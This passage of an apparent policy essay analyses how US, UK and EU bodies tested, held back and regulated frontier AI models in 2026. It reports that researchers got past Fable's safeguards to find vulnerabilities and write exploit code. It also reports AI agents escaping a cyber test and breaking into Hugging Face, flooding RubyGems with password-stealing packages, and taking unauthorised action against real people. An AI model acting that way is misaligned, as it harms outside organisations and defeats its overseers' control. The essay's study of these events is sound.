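The argument for White House control starts from the centre's previous lack of influence. When the government restricted two Anthropic models in June, CAISI had apparently tested one of them days earlier, and Fall had reportedly been briefed on its abilities. Transformer concludes that this work made little difference, because the decision resulted from a struggle among people with influence over the president. An independent report does little for safety if nobody reads it before deciding. Three officials working in the White House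 might at least be present when decisions are made.

They might also learn more. Testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a weapon sometimes requires secret information, and the executive order assigned the design of classified tests to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. Commerce has only a consultative role, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Closer ties could bring the centre's experts back into that work. Budd wanted the centre to work with the National Security Agency as well as publish.

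Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president might also bring the centre more money. Its annual allocation was still $10 million in November, about seven months after Lutnick reportedly invited the White House to help manage the centre. That is not much time, however, and Congress controls the budget.

Britain's institute is the best evidence that such a body can be close to political leaders and still publish. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The US could do the same by including the centre's leaders in White House discussions and letting them publish a summary of each test. The October plan, as reported, would include them in those discussions but does not guarantee that they could publish.

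The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, wants AI testing to be more independent of the White House. It points out that AI companies can lobby Trump directly, and that some have made large donations to him or to projects connected with him. Officials who work for the president's aides would face the same pressure. The center argues that only Congress can create and fund an independent testing authority.

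Congress has considered smaller steps. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee took up in June, would write the centre into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. A separate draft bill would authorise $100 million. Putting the centre in law would make it harder to abolish and might help it recruit. But Transformer warns that money alone would not give it authority, because no federal official or AI company is legally obliged to act on its findings.

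## How the US government held back frontier models in 2026

The US government has stronger tools than its testing centre. In June 2026 it forced two of the world's most capable models off the market within hours and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third model. Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order stating that it created no licence for AI models.

### What Executive Order 14409 says

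Most of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is about defending computer systems against attack. Its third section, on new models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to build a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers.

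Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still working on is covered. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government helps to choose these partners, which are mainly organisations that run critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before the partners get access, though some news reports describe them as a review before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before the public does.

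The order does not specify what happens if officials dislike what they find. It sets no standard that a model must meet before release, and it states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That statement conceded little because, as Just Security pointed out, the administration could not lawfully have created a permit without a statute, and the courts would have stopped an attempt. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted two practical weaknesses: the order brought no new money, and a voluntary scheme would miss dangerous models if their developers declined to take part.

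### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June, a week after the order. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who used it to defend their own systems.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It argued that applying the same standard to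 every developer would essentially halt new frontier models.

Export controls normally stop sensitive goods and technology from going abroad without a licence. The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export. The letter relied partly on a rule about foreign military intelligence, and Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave that concern a factual basis. But the rule concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, while the letter covered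 all foreigners. A customer of Anthropic with staff in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers.

The safety concern came from Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government has published no assessment of its own.

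Officials also seem to have worried that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). These partners reportedly included a South Korean telecommunications provider. This worry would help explain why the letter covered Mythos too, since a way past Fable's safeguards revealed little about a model with fewer safeguards.

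Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control office, defended the decision at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). Members asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report. He said the action "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his own office had made that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre. No other department had reviewed the letter, and Kessler said none had to.

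### The talks and the return of the models

Anthropic's staff met virtually with officials after the shutdown, and its technical staff went to the Commerce Department on 15 June, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, later met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic had good reason to settle quickly. It had filed confidentially to go public only weeks before, when investors valued it at more than $900 billion, Fortune (2026) reported.

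On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos again. His letter said he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to have it, but did not mention Fable. On 30 June he announced that the department had withdrawn the controls on both models after evaluating the "diversion risks" they now presented, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion means technology reaching someone the government wants to keep it from. Fable became available again the next day, after an absence of nearly three weeks.

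By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* noted that some users complained the model had got worse. Anthropic also promised the government more early access to its strongest models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, and computing power for government research.

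The company's tone had also changed. On 12 June it said that the directive did not meet the principles of a transparent and fair process. On 30 June it still wanted strong regulation with clear rules, but it called the outcome "a constructive resolution" and looked forward to deeper collaboration. It may simply have been satisfied. But unlike the firms in Leaver's model, a company that will need the same officials' goodwill for its next AI model has a reason to complain less. This weakens one of the main pressures on a regulator that delays too much.

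### The delay to GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still unavailable. The White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to give the model only to government-approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

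On 26 June, OpenAI opened a preview of GPT‑5.6 Sol to around 20 companies. It said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had limited access at the government's request but did not believe this kind of process should become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. OpenAI also reported that the model had not reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its own safety policy.

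CAISI, the Commerce Department's small testing centre, did further testing, so the department was doing at least some of the work even though the order had given it only a consultative role. OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, and released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

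OpenAI and the White House gave different accounts of how the delay ended. According to Fortune, OpenAI said it had received a green light from the government's leadership. When Axios reported the same thing, a White House official responded that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

### An unpublished framework

The White House said at the start of August that it had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the framework with those companies and others, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. People briefed on the meetings told Axios that it covered closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did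 not clearly define "state of the art". The framework left out open-weight models.

Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to release the framework publicly. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, described complaints from smaller developers. In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for the framework to be published. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely missed the preview that big companies got. The framework was still secret on 13 October, according to the policy analyst Adam Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. There is no sign that the White House has published it since.

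There is a good security argument for some of the secrecy. The order classifies the benchmark. Publishing it would show foreign governments which abilities most worry American intelligence agencies, and would let developers train a model to score just below the threshold. Companies will also hand over an unreleased model more readily if they trust officials to protect their trade secrets, which the order requires under the framework.

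The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, a distinction that Constantin (2026) also draws in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The government could therefore publish how long a review lasts, who makes the decision, how a company can challenge it and what qualifies an organisation as a trusted partner, without revealing the test questions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres with security clearance check the standard, which would give officials a second opinion without making the classified material public.

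### Is it a licence?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner, of the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the government's steps add up to a licence, though no single step created one. Officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who can have it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI's cooperation was formally voluntary, but the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner also worries about favouritism, because without public rules a president could give one political party early access to a powerful model, or hold back a company's model while a competitor in which the president had invested released its own.

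Kessler's testimony is the best evidence for Conner's view. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler answered that companies now knew his office had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. Because companies face a penalty for staying out, the scheme he described is not voluntary. Analysts elsewhere on the political spectrum agree about the effect. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that events in June confirmed its author's earlier judgement that the order amounted to involuntary preapproval.

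Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute dislikes the idea of an "FDA for AI", but thinks the White House's process may be worse. The FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, under powers that Congress has defined, and companies can see its reasons and appeal. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), Londoño writes that the White House's process has little or none of this. Nobody outside it knows what made the models too dangerous to sell, or what would make them safe enough.

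That comparison is a little generous to the FDA, which began routinely publishing its rejection letters only in 2025. The White House was also far quicker. Each of these disputes ended in less than three weeks, while the FDA took about two years on average to approve the drugs in Carpenter's 2004 study. The drawback of this speed is that a court can hardly rule on a restriction that the government withdraws after 18 days.

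Londoño also concludes that companies which avoid the tests will probably face retaliation. More troublingly, the Anthropic case suggests that even full cooperation doesn't protect a company. Anthropic said it had worked with the US government for weeks before the launch to look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards, but the government still stopped the model three days after release. A drug company with an FDA approval can at least sell its drug until the agency follows a legal process to withdraw it. The scheme burdens AI developers as a licence would, but doesn't give them that assurance, which is a licence's main benefit.

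### Blame and credit under a voluntary scheme

Officials in this position can block a model when someone raises an alarm and take credit when it returns. If a model they did not block causes harm, they can say the company chose to release it. This should make them lenient most of the time and very strict after a prominent warning.

In the earlier hypothetical, releasing a harmful model loses 100 units and holding back a good one loses 10, so the right threshold for blocking a model is about a 9% chance of harm. Suppose that before any warning, officials would take only 5 units of blame for a disaster, because the scheme is voluntary, but the company would make sure they took all 10 for a delay. They would then allow any model with a chance of harm below 10/15, or 67%. Now suppose a large company warns them in writing. They would take the full 100 units of blame for a disaster if they ignored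 the warning, and credit for later restoring the model would cancel 8 of the 10 units for a delay. Their threshold would drop to 2/102, or about 2%. The same officials could in May allow a model with a 50% chance of causing harm and in June block one with a 5% chance.

The public record fits parts of this. CAISI had apparently tested one of Anthropic's models days before the ban, and officials let the launch go ahead, then acted once Amazon's report reached them. When Mythos returned, a Commerce spokesman told Semafor that in two weeks the department had "worked diligently to ensure America remains the global leader in AI". Before anyone had accused GPT-5.6 of doing harm, the White House was already saying that release decisions belonged to the companies. Hood's agency strategy works best when officials assign responsibility in advance, as the White House did here.

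But Lutnick's conduct does not fit the theory well. His letter of 26 June said that he personally had determined that the safeguards were adequate. Someone mainly concerned with avoiding blame would have left that sentence out, because journalists would have quoted it against him if a trusted partner had misused Mythos in July, just as they could blame an FDA official who had signed an approval.

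The secrecy is also ambiguous evidence of blame avoidance. Hood describes officials defending themselves by pointing to protocols, which they cannot do with an unpublished framework. But keeping it unpublished lets them treat each case as they like without anyone being able to prove that they broke their own rules. That looks more like a wish for control, as did the White House's move to direct the testing centre. Spreading responsibility among several officials fits blame avoidance better. Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, noted that Lutnick, Bessent and the national cyber director were leading the White House's AI oversight together, with nobody in sole charge.

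### Emergency, quarrel or inexperience

The government may have faced a real emergency. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the best human experts. If officials learned that the public version might be less secure than they had thought, shutting it off before investigating was defensible. Conner concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

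This explains the suspicion of foreign partners and the caution over GPT-5.6. It explains the response to Amazon's report less well. If Anthropic's tests are right, models that stayed on sale throughout could do everything in that report, so removing Fable did little to limit attackers. An emergency also does not easily explain the later decision to leave open models out of the framework. Testing before release is more valuable for open models because a developer cannot recall them once people have downloaded them. Officials may have thought that the most capable American models would all be closed for the time being, but they have not explained the choice.

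The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February, and the administration was in court defending its attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk". For two weeks it was reasonable to suspect that the export controls were part of the same dispute. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from the hold on GPT-5.6 that Anthropic was not being singled out.

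This is only a partial answer, because OpenAI got a request before its launch and kept some customers, while Anthropic got a legal order after its launch and lost all of its customers for both models. Some of that difference comes from timing, since officials could not ask Anthropic to delay a model it had already released. OpenAI had also been discussing its launch with the administration since before the ban. Officials had just blocked one company's model and would have looked biased if they had let a rival release a similar one two weeks later. The hold on GPT-5.6 could therefore reflect a worry about appearing unfair as well as about hackers. The quarrel may have affected how harshly the government acted, but it cannot be the main reason for a policy that soon covered both companies.

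Inexperience accounts for a lot of what went wrong. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that officials had dismissed the risks and so had done "no preparatory work" and hired none of the experts they needed, according to PYMNTS. Khan is a critic from the other party, but the details support him. The first letter gave no specifics, and the officials who wrote it either did not realise or did not mind that a ban on foreigners would cut off Americans too. The testing centre was small and had recently changed heads. In the second case, the request came before launch and the argument was much shorter, as one would expect from officials who were learning.

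Inexperience is a poor explanation for what happened after August, however. By then officials had written their rules and discussed them with the largest companies, but they still kept them secret from everyone else. I think the June letter was a hasty response to a frightening report, probably made harsher by bad relations with the company, but the secrecy has most likely continued because unpublished rules benefit officials.

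### Held too long or released too soon?

Whether the Fable hold was worthwhile depends on what it cost and how much danger it removed. If, for illustration, losing the model cost its users $50 million a day, the eighteen-day hold would have cost them $900 million. It would then have been worthwhile if it cut the chance of a $90 billion cyberattack by more than one percentage point. Nobody has published figures for the cost or the reduction in risk, but some must exist.

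CAISI's full test results would help most. Anthropic says that the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the results show that the old ones were nearly as good, keeping Fable off the market did little for safety. Mythos's partners were using it to find weaknesses in their own systems, so comparing how many vulnerabilities they fixed in the weeks before and after the shutdown would give a rough idea of what defenders lost. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI could list the changes that Altman says it made during the talks, and testers could check whether any of them made the model harder to misuse.

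Evidence that the models came back too soon might include a test that officials had planned but not finished, a written objection from one of the agencies, or a serious attack that investigators traced to an ability the government had already been worried about. The British institute has said that its most thorough tests take several weeks. GPT-5.6's preview lasted less than two weeks, although officials had seen the model earlier.

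The review may also have been too narrow. The June disputes were about people misusing models, but in the British institute's cyber test that summer, Mythos 5 itself took unauthorised action against real people. Testing how well Fable's filters stop a criminal would not show whether the underlying model would take such action when working alone. The order's benchmark measures cyber abilities, and it is not clear whether the unpublished framework covers anything else.

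A few months without an incident would not show whether releasing a model had been safe. If the release carried a 2% chance of catastrophe, there would be no catastrophe 49 times out of 50, and the officials who had allowed it would look as wise as if it had carried no risk.

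## The European AI Office: a regulator with power to fine

The European Union's AI Office has legal powers that the British and American testing centres lack. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from AI developers, require access to their models and fine them. As of 2 December 2026, there was no public sign that it had fined anyone or restricted a model.

### An office inside the Commission

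The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The EU's AI Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission, so references to the office in the law are references to the Commission. The office works under a politician, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. The EU's food safety authority, by contrast, has its own director, who can tell critics that values are a matter for politicians.

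Virkkunen also promotes AI. In an interview for the EU auditors' magazine, ECA Journal (2026), she said, "I want this continent to become an AI Continent". Her office invites European AI companies to present their products to a network of innovation centres, and its lead scientific adviser works on "innovation and adoption" as well as on testing models. The FAA had a similar duty to promote the industry it regulated until Congress removed it in 1996. The conflict is milder in Europe because most of the strongest models are American, so the office seldom has to choose between enforcing the law and protecting a European developer. But many European companies build their products on those American models and would suffer if the office took one off the market.

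### Duties and powers

The AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, secure them against attack and report serious incidents. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year.

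The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, did not change that timetable. It postponed separate rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office also has more work because it now supervises products that a company builds on its own model.

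Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes powers that become steadily more severe.

| Power | What the office can do |
|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so |
| Measures (Article 93) | Tell a company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
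| Fines (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. A company can also face a fine for ignoring a request or answering it inaccurately, according to *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), a post on the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. Testers can ask for a model's source code and its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. They can also make the company switch off any logging that would show what the testers did. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding that the company broke the law. In other cases, a company facing a fine gets at least 21 days to reply to the preliminary findings.

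A company still doesn't need the AI Office's permission to release a model, so the office is more like a bank supervisor than like the FDA.

### A code written with the companies

The Act's safety duties are broad, so the Commission had independent experts draft a code of practice, with companies and other groups taking part. Signing is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, but Meta did not. The Commission has promised signatories "increased trust" and told other developers to expect more requests for information.

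The Commission had good reason to involve the companies, since they know most about how their models work and how to test them. But the code also spreads responsibility. If a signatory's model does serious harm, the company can say that it followed a code the Commission had approved. The Commission can reply that independent experts wrote the code and most of the industry accepted it. This arrangement fits Hood's account of delegation and of protocols used as protection against blame.

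The code could also make the office reluctant to find fault. If a company followed the code and its model was still dangerous, the office would have to admit that the code was inadequate. Examiners at Silicon Valley Bank faced a similar problem when new evidence contradicted their colleagues' recent ratings. A good test would be whether the office ever acts against a signatory over a risk that the code overlooked.

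### Which incidents companies must report

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cyber test and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Of the about 1,200 agents involved, 700 joined the attack. OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office, but it is not clear that the law required it to.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), by the legal research group LawAI, explains why. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious injury, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Lawmakers wrote this definition for finished products and did not adapt it when they added rules for models. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, so a purely digital break-in might not count.

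The Commission's guidelines and the code both count serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable incidents, but neither binds the courts. OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal passwords. It has not said whether it reported the June breach of an Australian government health portal.

A report can also be awkward for the office, because it puts evidence of a danger in the office's files. Officials who mainly wanted to avoid blame would prefer a narrow definition of what developers must report, so that they could say nobody had told them. The Commission chose a wider definition, which counts against blame avoidance as the main motive, but it did so in 2025, before it had any embarrassing incidents to deal with.

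### The first four months of enforcement

Before August, the office relied on private talks with companies, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. On its website, the European Commission called these talks "a first tool of choice" and said that, in one important way, "nothing changes in August".

The office nevertheless sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers. Mätzler had found the office's earlier approach "very cooperative". The Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web reported in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) that the requests went to more than 30 developers. Some were about the safety of advanced models. Others were about copyright and transparency, and went particularly to companies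 that had skipped the voluntary talks or had not published a training summary.

The Commission's language then became tougher. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

By mid-October the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported this. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office thought these insufficient, according to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026). The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, confirmed that the office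 had asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment. The office also asked whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. The scientific panel, a group of 60 outside experts, contributed questions.

News reports call this an investigation, but the Commission can demand information before it opens the formal proceedings that may lead to a fine. By 2 December, it had not announced any such proceedings or any order for access to a model.

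The office sent its first requests 22 days after its new powers began, which does not look like forbearance. Asking questions takes little effort, though, and commits the office to very little. It will face a harder decision once it has the answers, because it will then know about any problem and can be blamed for ignoring it.

### What a new office has to prove

*The promise of bureaucratic reputation approaches for the EU regulatory state*, a 2019 conceptual paper by Busuioc and Rimkutė with no new data, describes how researchers could apply Carpenter's ideas to EU agencies. It argues that most EU agencies need the Commission to turn their opinions into law and national authorities to carry them out, so they depend heavily on others believing they are competent. That belief is officially supposed to rest on independent expertise, but in practice audiences care about all four parts of reputation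 that Carpenter described, and they often disagree.

In the glyphosate dispute, for example, the World Health Organization's cancer agency openly contradicted the European Food Safety Authority. The cancer agency had no power over the food authority, but its disagreement strengthened other critics' case and contributed to an inquiry by the European Parliament. Britain's AI Security Institute could have a similar effect on the AI Office if it found a serious danger in a model whose safety assessment the office had accepted.

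Busuioc and Rimkutė also summarise earlier studies. Rimkutė's 2018 study of reputational threats found that regulators with different audiences protected their reputations in different ways and so reached conflicting scientific conclusions. A study of EU agencies' communication found that, over time, the agencies came to justify themselves on grounds beyond technical expertise. Busuioc's research found that concern for reputation affects whether national regulators cooperate with an EU agency or defend their own remit.

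The findings only partly apply to the AI Office, because it can compel companies to cooperate and is not a separate agency. But legal power does not make the Office good at evaluating models. It still has to convince developers that it will notice a misleading answer, and scientists that its tests are sound. The European Parliament wants evidence that the Office protects people, and judges will check whether it followed the rules.

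The office will probably find its technical reputation the hardest to establish with its present staff. It had more than 140 employees, just over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a reply by Virkkunen in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people. The British institute, which has no enforcement role, has at least twice as many technical staff. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

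The expert panel helps, but independence rules limit whom the office can appoint to test a model. When choosing an outside evaluator, the Commission must consider any contract the evaluator has had with an AI developer in the previous 12 months. Many of the best evaluators work for developers or sell them tests.

### Pressure to act and pressure to hold back

Members of the European Parliament have pressed the office to do more. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from "a company blog post" and urged the office to use its powers more actively. OpenAI did notify the office, so his complaint may have been about whether the notification or the blog post came first. LawAI wants the office to interpret the reporting duty broadly, so that companies must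 also report attacks by unreleased models.

Industry has pushed for lighter rules. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, arguing that it went beyond the Act, and the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. National governments also wanted lighter rules, and agreed to the delays in the Omnibus. Many have been slow to prepare for their own part in enforcement. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which authority would be their point of contact, which was due by August 2025.

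The United States can retaliate against officials involved in enforcement. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social media company X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Later that month the US government imposed visa bans on five Europeans, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed that law. Europe also depends on American models for its security. Anthropic has offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, and a serious dispute could put such offers at risk.

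Formal letters and stern public statements suit an office under these pressures because they show Parliament that it is active and put little burden on companies. But a careful investigator would also begin by asking questions, and a small staff can write letters more easily than test a frontier model. The record so far therefore fits blame avoidance, ordinary good practice and a staff shortage about equally well.

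On 9 October, Virkkunen said that the EU's existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). She thereby gave up one possible excuse, since someone preparing to avoid blame might have said that the law had a gap and asked legislators to fill it.

### An important case or an easy one

The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents would make an important first case, but the Commission might lose. Lawyers quoted by Constantin say the Act's research exemption covers testing. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. LawAI replies that GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, before the break-in. The attack also happened before the office could impose fines, which OpenAI's lawyers could use in its defence.

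A missing training summary would be much easier to prove. Suppose the important case has a 40% chance of success and would prevent 100 units of harm, while the easy one has a 90% chance and would prevent 20. On average, the important case would prevent 40 units of harm and the easy one 18. But if the office gains 10 units of reputation from any win and loses 15 from any defeat, it would lose 5 units on average from the important case and gain 7.5 from the easy one, so it would choose the easy one. If winning the important case brought 50 units of reputation instead, the office would gain 11 on average from that case and would choose it, which is also the better choice for the public.

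The Commission's enforcement against X suggests that it may finish the easier parts of a case first. It opened proceedings in December 2023, less than four months after the largest platforms came under the Digital Services Act. Two years later, it fined X over its blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, but it had not yet decided the more contentious allegations about illegal content.

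An easy first case would be weak evidence of self-protection, since a new office has good reason to practise on something simple. The evidence would be stronger if the office fined a small developer over paperwork while letting the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic lapse. Internal documents in which officials ranked possible cases by legal risk, with little discussion of harm, would be stronger evidence still.

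The office could also settle a case under Article 93, which lets a company offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can make these commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Both sides would avoid a court ruling on whether the Act covers models under test. A settlement could improve safety if it required, for example, outside checks of test environments and deadlines for reporting escapes. A vague promise to improve security would mainly protect the office and the company from criticism.

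## What the cases have in common and what they predict for model approval

Of the eight cases so far, only the FDA after thalidomide seems to have been too cautious for years at a time. The FAA and the bank supervisors were too lenient when it mattered most. The table compares the features that seem to push officials toward caution or leniency. Its last column is a judgement, and the entries for the AI bodies are tentative.

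| Case | Who sees harm | Who sees delay | Can people trace harm to an official decision? | Can officials reverse the decision? | Who supplies the evidence | Who controls money or access | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA after thalidomide | Press and public | Companies, a few specialists | Yes | Only with embarrassment | Companies | Congress | Caution |
| FDA under pressure | Often nobody, as with Vioxx | Companies, organised patients | Sometimes | Slowly | Companies | Congress, White House, companies paying fees | Leniency on some drugs |
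| FAA and the 737 MAX | Everyone, after a crash | Boeing, airlines | Yes | Yes, at great cost | Boeing | Congress | Leniency |
| Bank supervisors | Everyone, after a failure | The bank | Only once the files are public | A low grade, yes; a closure, no | The bank | The Fed's Board | Leniency |
| UK AI Security Institute | Readers of its reports | Developers | Rarely, since it approves nothing | It makes no release decision | Its own tests of companies' models | Ministers, companies, Washington | Unclear |
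| US testing centre | Mostly officials | Developers | Rarely, since it approves nothing | It makes no release decision | Its own tests of companies' models | Commerce Department, White House, Congress | Unclear |
| White House holds | Everyone, after an attack | Developers, customers | Partly, since release is formally voluntary | Yes, within weeks | Companies, the testing centre | The president | Leniency, then caution |
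| European AI Office | Organisations that models attack | Developers, customers | Partly | Yes, subject to the courts | Companies | The Commission, national governments | Too early to tell |

In every row, companies supply either the evidence or the models that officials test, so dependence on companies cannot explain why the FDA once leaned towards caution and the FAA towards leniency. Who notices delay may explain the difference better. Hardly anyone outside the drug industry noticed delays in drug approval in the 1960s, whereas AIDS patients and Boeing's customers knew which drugs or aircraft they were waiting for.

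Visible harm does not by itself make a regulator careful. Air crashes are among the most visible harms, but the FAA kept the MAX flying after the first one, when officials could still think the danger was small and the pilots were partly responsible. Fear of an embarrassing reversal can also delay both approvals and action against approved products, which is how the FDA could be slow to approve drugs in general and slow to act on Vioxx.

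### How much eight cases can show

Six features with two possible values each can combine in 64 ways, and eight cases cover at most eight of them. Readers can use the table to see which features might matter, but not to rank them. Anyone filling it in also knows how each case ended, which makes it easy to remember the features that fit the outcome.

The cases are also not a fair sample. Thalidomide, the MAX and Silicon Valley Bank are famous because of disasters, while a year in which the FAA certifies several safe aircraft doesn't lead to an inquiry. Six of the eight cases are mainly American. Two of them concern the same agency and two more the same administration, largely over the same summer, so there are fewer than eight independent observations.

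Comparisons within a single agency, such as those in Carpenter's work on press coverage and review deadlines, are better evidence, so forecasts based on them deserve more trust than forecasts based on the table alone.

### What approval regulation needs

Medicines suit approval regulation rather well, and Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, ask whether frontier models do too. They argue that compulsory testing and the regulator's veto strengthen each other. A company runs more tests than it would choose to because the regulator's standard is higher than its own. It also behaves well because it will soon need approval for another product. They take no view on whether the system is efficient for drugs.

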